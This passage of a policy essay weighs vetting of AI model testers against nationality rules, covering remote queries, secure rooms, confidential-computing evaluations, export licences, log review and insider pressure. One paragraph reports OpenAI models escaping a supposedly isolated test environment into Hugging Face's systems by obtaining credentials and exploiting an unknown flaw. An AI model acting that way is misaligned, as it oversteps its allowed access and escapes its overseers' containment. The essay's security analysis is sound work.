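Vetting is a good substitute only if it also catches enough hostile users. In that example, the nationality rule excluded the people responsible for 60 percent of the loss caused by users, so vetting would have to prevent about as much loss to match it. Khawam and Schnabel don't estimate how much it would prevent. Vetting does examine the two hostile users whom the nationality rule admitted unchecked, and the operator can add logging and tighter permissions to catch some of those who pass vetting.

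### Letting outsiders test a model they don't hold

An operator can also reduce how much it has to trust a tester by limiting what the tester can take away. The simplest method is remote queries. The non-profit OpenMined makes PySyft, software for running such queries. A researcher proposes questions, the model's owner approves them, and the researcher receives the answers but learns nothing else about the owner's system, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). The weights stay where they are, but an owner who approves each question can refuse awkward ones and learns what the tester is looking for.

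A secure room avoids some of this. The tester works at the owner's machine, without a phone or an internet connection, and leaves with only approved notes and what she remembers. But the room has to be as isolated as its operator thinks it is. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, starting from a test environment that, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, OpenAI believed was isolated. Vetting the testers would not have helped, because the models got out by obtaining credentials and finding an unknown software flaw.

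Confidential computing protects a developer's model from the tester and the tester's questions from the developer. It uses processors that keep data encrypted in memory, so the machine's owner normally can't read it. The two sides first agree on a program to run the test. The processor then produces a signed record proving that it is running only that program. Both sides check the record before sending their encrypted files, which only the agreed program can decrypt.

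OpenMined tried this in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic, but used only public material, including GPT-2, an old, freely downloadable model. Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a proprietary model in August 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an American auditing group, put unpublished questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's responses.

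That is progress for testers who worry that a developer will train its models on their questions. It also lets a foreign institute test a model without being able to copy it. But Flash-Lite is a small model that the public could already use, so Google risked much less than it would have with an unreleased one.

The pilot also ran on Google's own cloud. The makers of these processors don't guarantee protection against physical attacks on the hardware, according to Thiergart and colleagues, so the testers still had to trust Google not to tamper with its machines.

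Confidential computing does little about dangerous answers, because the tester still reads them. It can also make misuse harder to spot, because the developer can't see or log the questions. The agreed program could protect the answers too by releasing only a final score. That would suit a multiple-choice chemistry test, but a tester who wants to know why a model attacked a real person's software needs to read what it did. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that deeper access made government testers more effective at finding weaknesses, so limiting access also creates a safety risk.

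### How graded access can fail

Vetting doesn't replace an export licence where a role needs one. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) allow only one person per application. The employer must supply the person's passport, visa, and a CV that covers military service and explains every gap in work or study, along with a control plan. The employer then reports to BIS every year on the person's immigration and employment status.

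BIS's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts its conditions. The guidelines don't include a timeline for the decision, and the employer has to keep the person it is applying for away from the controlled work while it waits. A facility that tests models shortly before release should therefore apply when it hires a tester rather than when the model arrives.

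California law creates a different problem for the many AI developers based there. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate's background must tell the candidate in writing, get permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer whose group helps companies counter economic espionage, argues in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) that this prevents companies from checking for foreign influence, because they shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. He wants Congress to override the law for technology companies.

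The concern is reasonable, since a real spy who read such a report would learn what the investigators had missed. But the right to a copy also protects an honest candidate whom an investigator has confused with someone else, which can easily happen with common names. Khawam and Schnabel suggest overriding only the procedural requirements, and only for defined sensitive roles. They would also let the government do the sensitive part of the check, keep the details and send the company a recommendation. This would avoid the disclosure problem, but a candidate who lost a job because of a secret recommendation could not correct an error in it. Candidates would need a way to appeal to someone who can see the file.

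The government has offered to help with vetting, but only in general terms. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the order to Anthropic, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting, so the memorandum doesn't oblige any agency to vet anyone. It also mentions only private companies, which leaves out public universities that run supercomputers.

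Vetting can also become a nationality rule unintentionally. Under the arms rules, substantive contacts with nationals of a restricted country, such as China, create a presumption of risk. Almost every Chinese citizen abroad is in touch with other Chinese nationals, such as their parents. If a reviewer treats that contact as substantive, the presumption applies to nearly all Chinese applicants. DDTC, the State Department office that runs the arms rules, calls the standard discretionary, so two reviewers could decide the same case differently.

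An operator can check for this problem by comparing refusal rates among applicants for the same role. Suppose reviewers refuse 8 of the 20 Chinese citizens who apply to test models (40 percent) and 10 of the 330 other applicants (3 percent). Real ties to Chinese institutions might explain some of the gap, so a second reviewer should reread the eight files. If the first reviewers cited only relatives in China in most of them, the facility is in effect excluding people by nationality, despite spending four hours on each person's review.

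The last and most ordinary failure is that nobody reads the logs the facility keeps. If each of the 350 testers asks a model 200 questions a month, reading all 70,000 at a minute each would take about 1,170 hours. That would require more than eight full-time reviewers, three times the staff needed for the vetting. Reading a random 5 percent would take 58 hours a month. If a tester asked ten improper questions in a month, that sample would have a 40 percent chance of including at least one. Software could direct reviewers to the more suspicious questions, though a careful thief would try to make their questions look ordinary.

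Lyons describes monitoring for insider threats as a cost that brings companies no revenue, and wants tax credits to help security teams win budget arguments. A facility could also set aside reviewers' hours before it opens any sensitive accounts. If it doesn't have enough hours to check the logs of 350 testers, it should have fewer testers.

### People who come under pressure after passing

The main argument for a nationality rule is that vetting can't rule out later pressure from a foreign state. Lyons told senators that Chinese citizens face prison if they refuse to cooperate with their government, and that the state also coerces people through their families and by banning them from leaving the country. At most, frequent vetting might reveal such pressure sooner.

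Contact and travel reports help a little, but they depend on people being willing to make them. A tester who expects to lose her job for reporting a threat has good reason to keep quiet. Lyons wants Chinese researchers who come under pressure to be able to report it and receive protection instead of prosecution. A facility could similarly promise that testers who report threats will move to other work on full pay while it investigates.

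The better protection is to limit what one frightened person can do. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations on protected models, so a foreign state would have to control both. They would also cap how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 1 megabit per second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about three months. Both measures work just as well against an American who is tempted to steal the weights for money.

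None of them stops a tester from memorising a dangerous answer, so the pressure argument remains strong for secrets that short.

### Where exclusion by nationality remains

Some tests use classified information, and the US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. A developer or university can't replace a clearance with its own vetting. But according to the eCFR, US arms rules let some British and Australian citizens who also hold another nationality receive re-exported classified defence items without a further licence, if they have a suitable clearance from the US, British or Australian government. A similar arrangement could let cleared British testers join a classified model test.

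Arms-controlled information is harder to restrict because a model can produce it unexpectedly. The Law Reform Institute, an American non-profit, asked public models from four US developers about several categories of weapons. Each model produced information that was probably arms-controlled in at least one category, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The institute used plain questions and did not try to bypass the safeguards, but nobody built the items to check the answers.

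US policy is to refuse arms licences for Chinese nationals, so Khawam and Schnabel would exclude them from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but not from the model as a whole. A Chinese engineer could still check whether the same model writes safe code or gives honest answers in Mandarin.

Exclusion by country probably adds the most security when testers remove the safeguards from a model more capable than any the public has. But it can also make these tests worse if the person best able to judge a model's advice on nerve agents is Chinese. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger.

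Where the law doesn't require excluding people by nationality, exclusion is easiest to defend when it covers only a few roles involving secrets a person could memorise, the country's courts allow it, and the operator has evidence that a particular state is trying to get those secrets. A facility that has just received its first unreleased model and has no one trained to vet testers might also exclude some nationalities from that model for a few months. It should set an end date at the start, because once the restriction is in place, staff will feel little pressure to hire the reviewers who could replace it.
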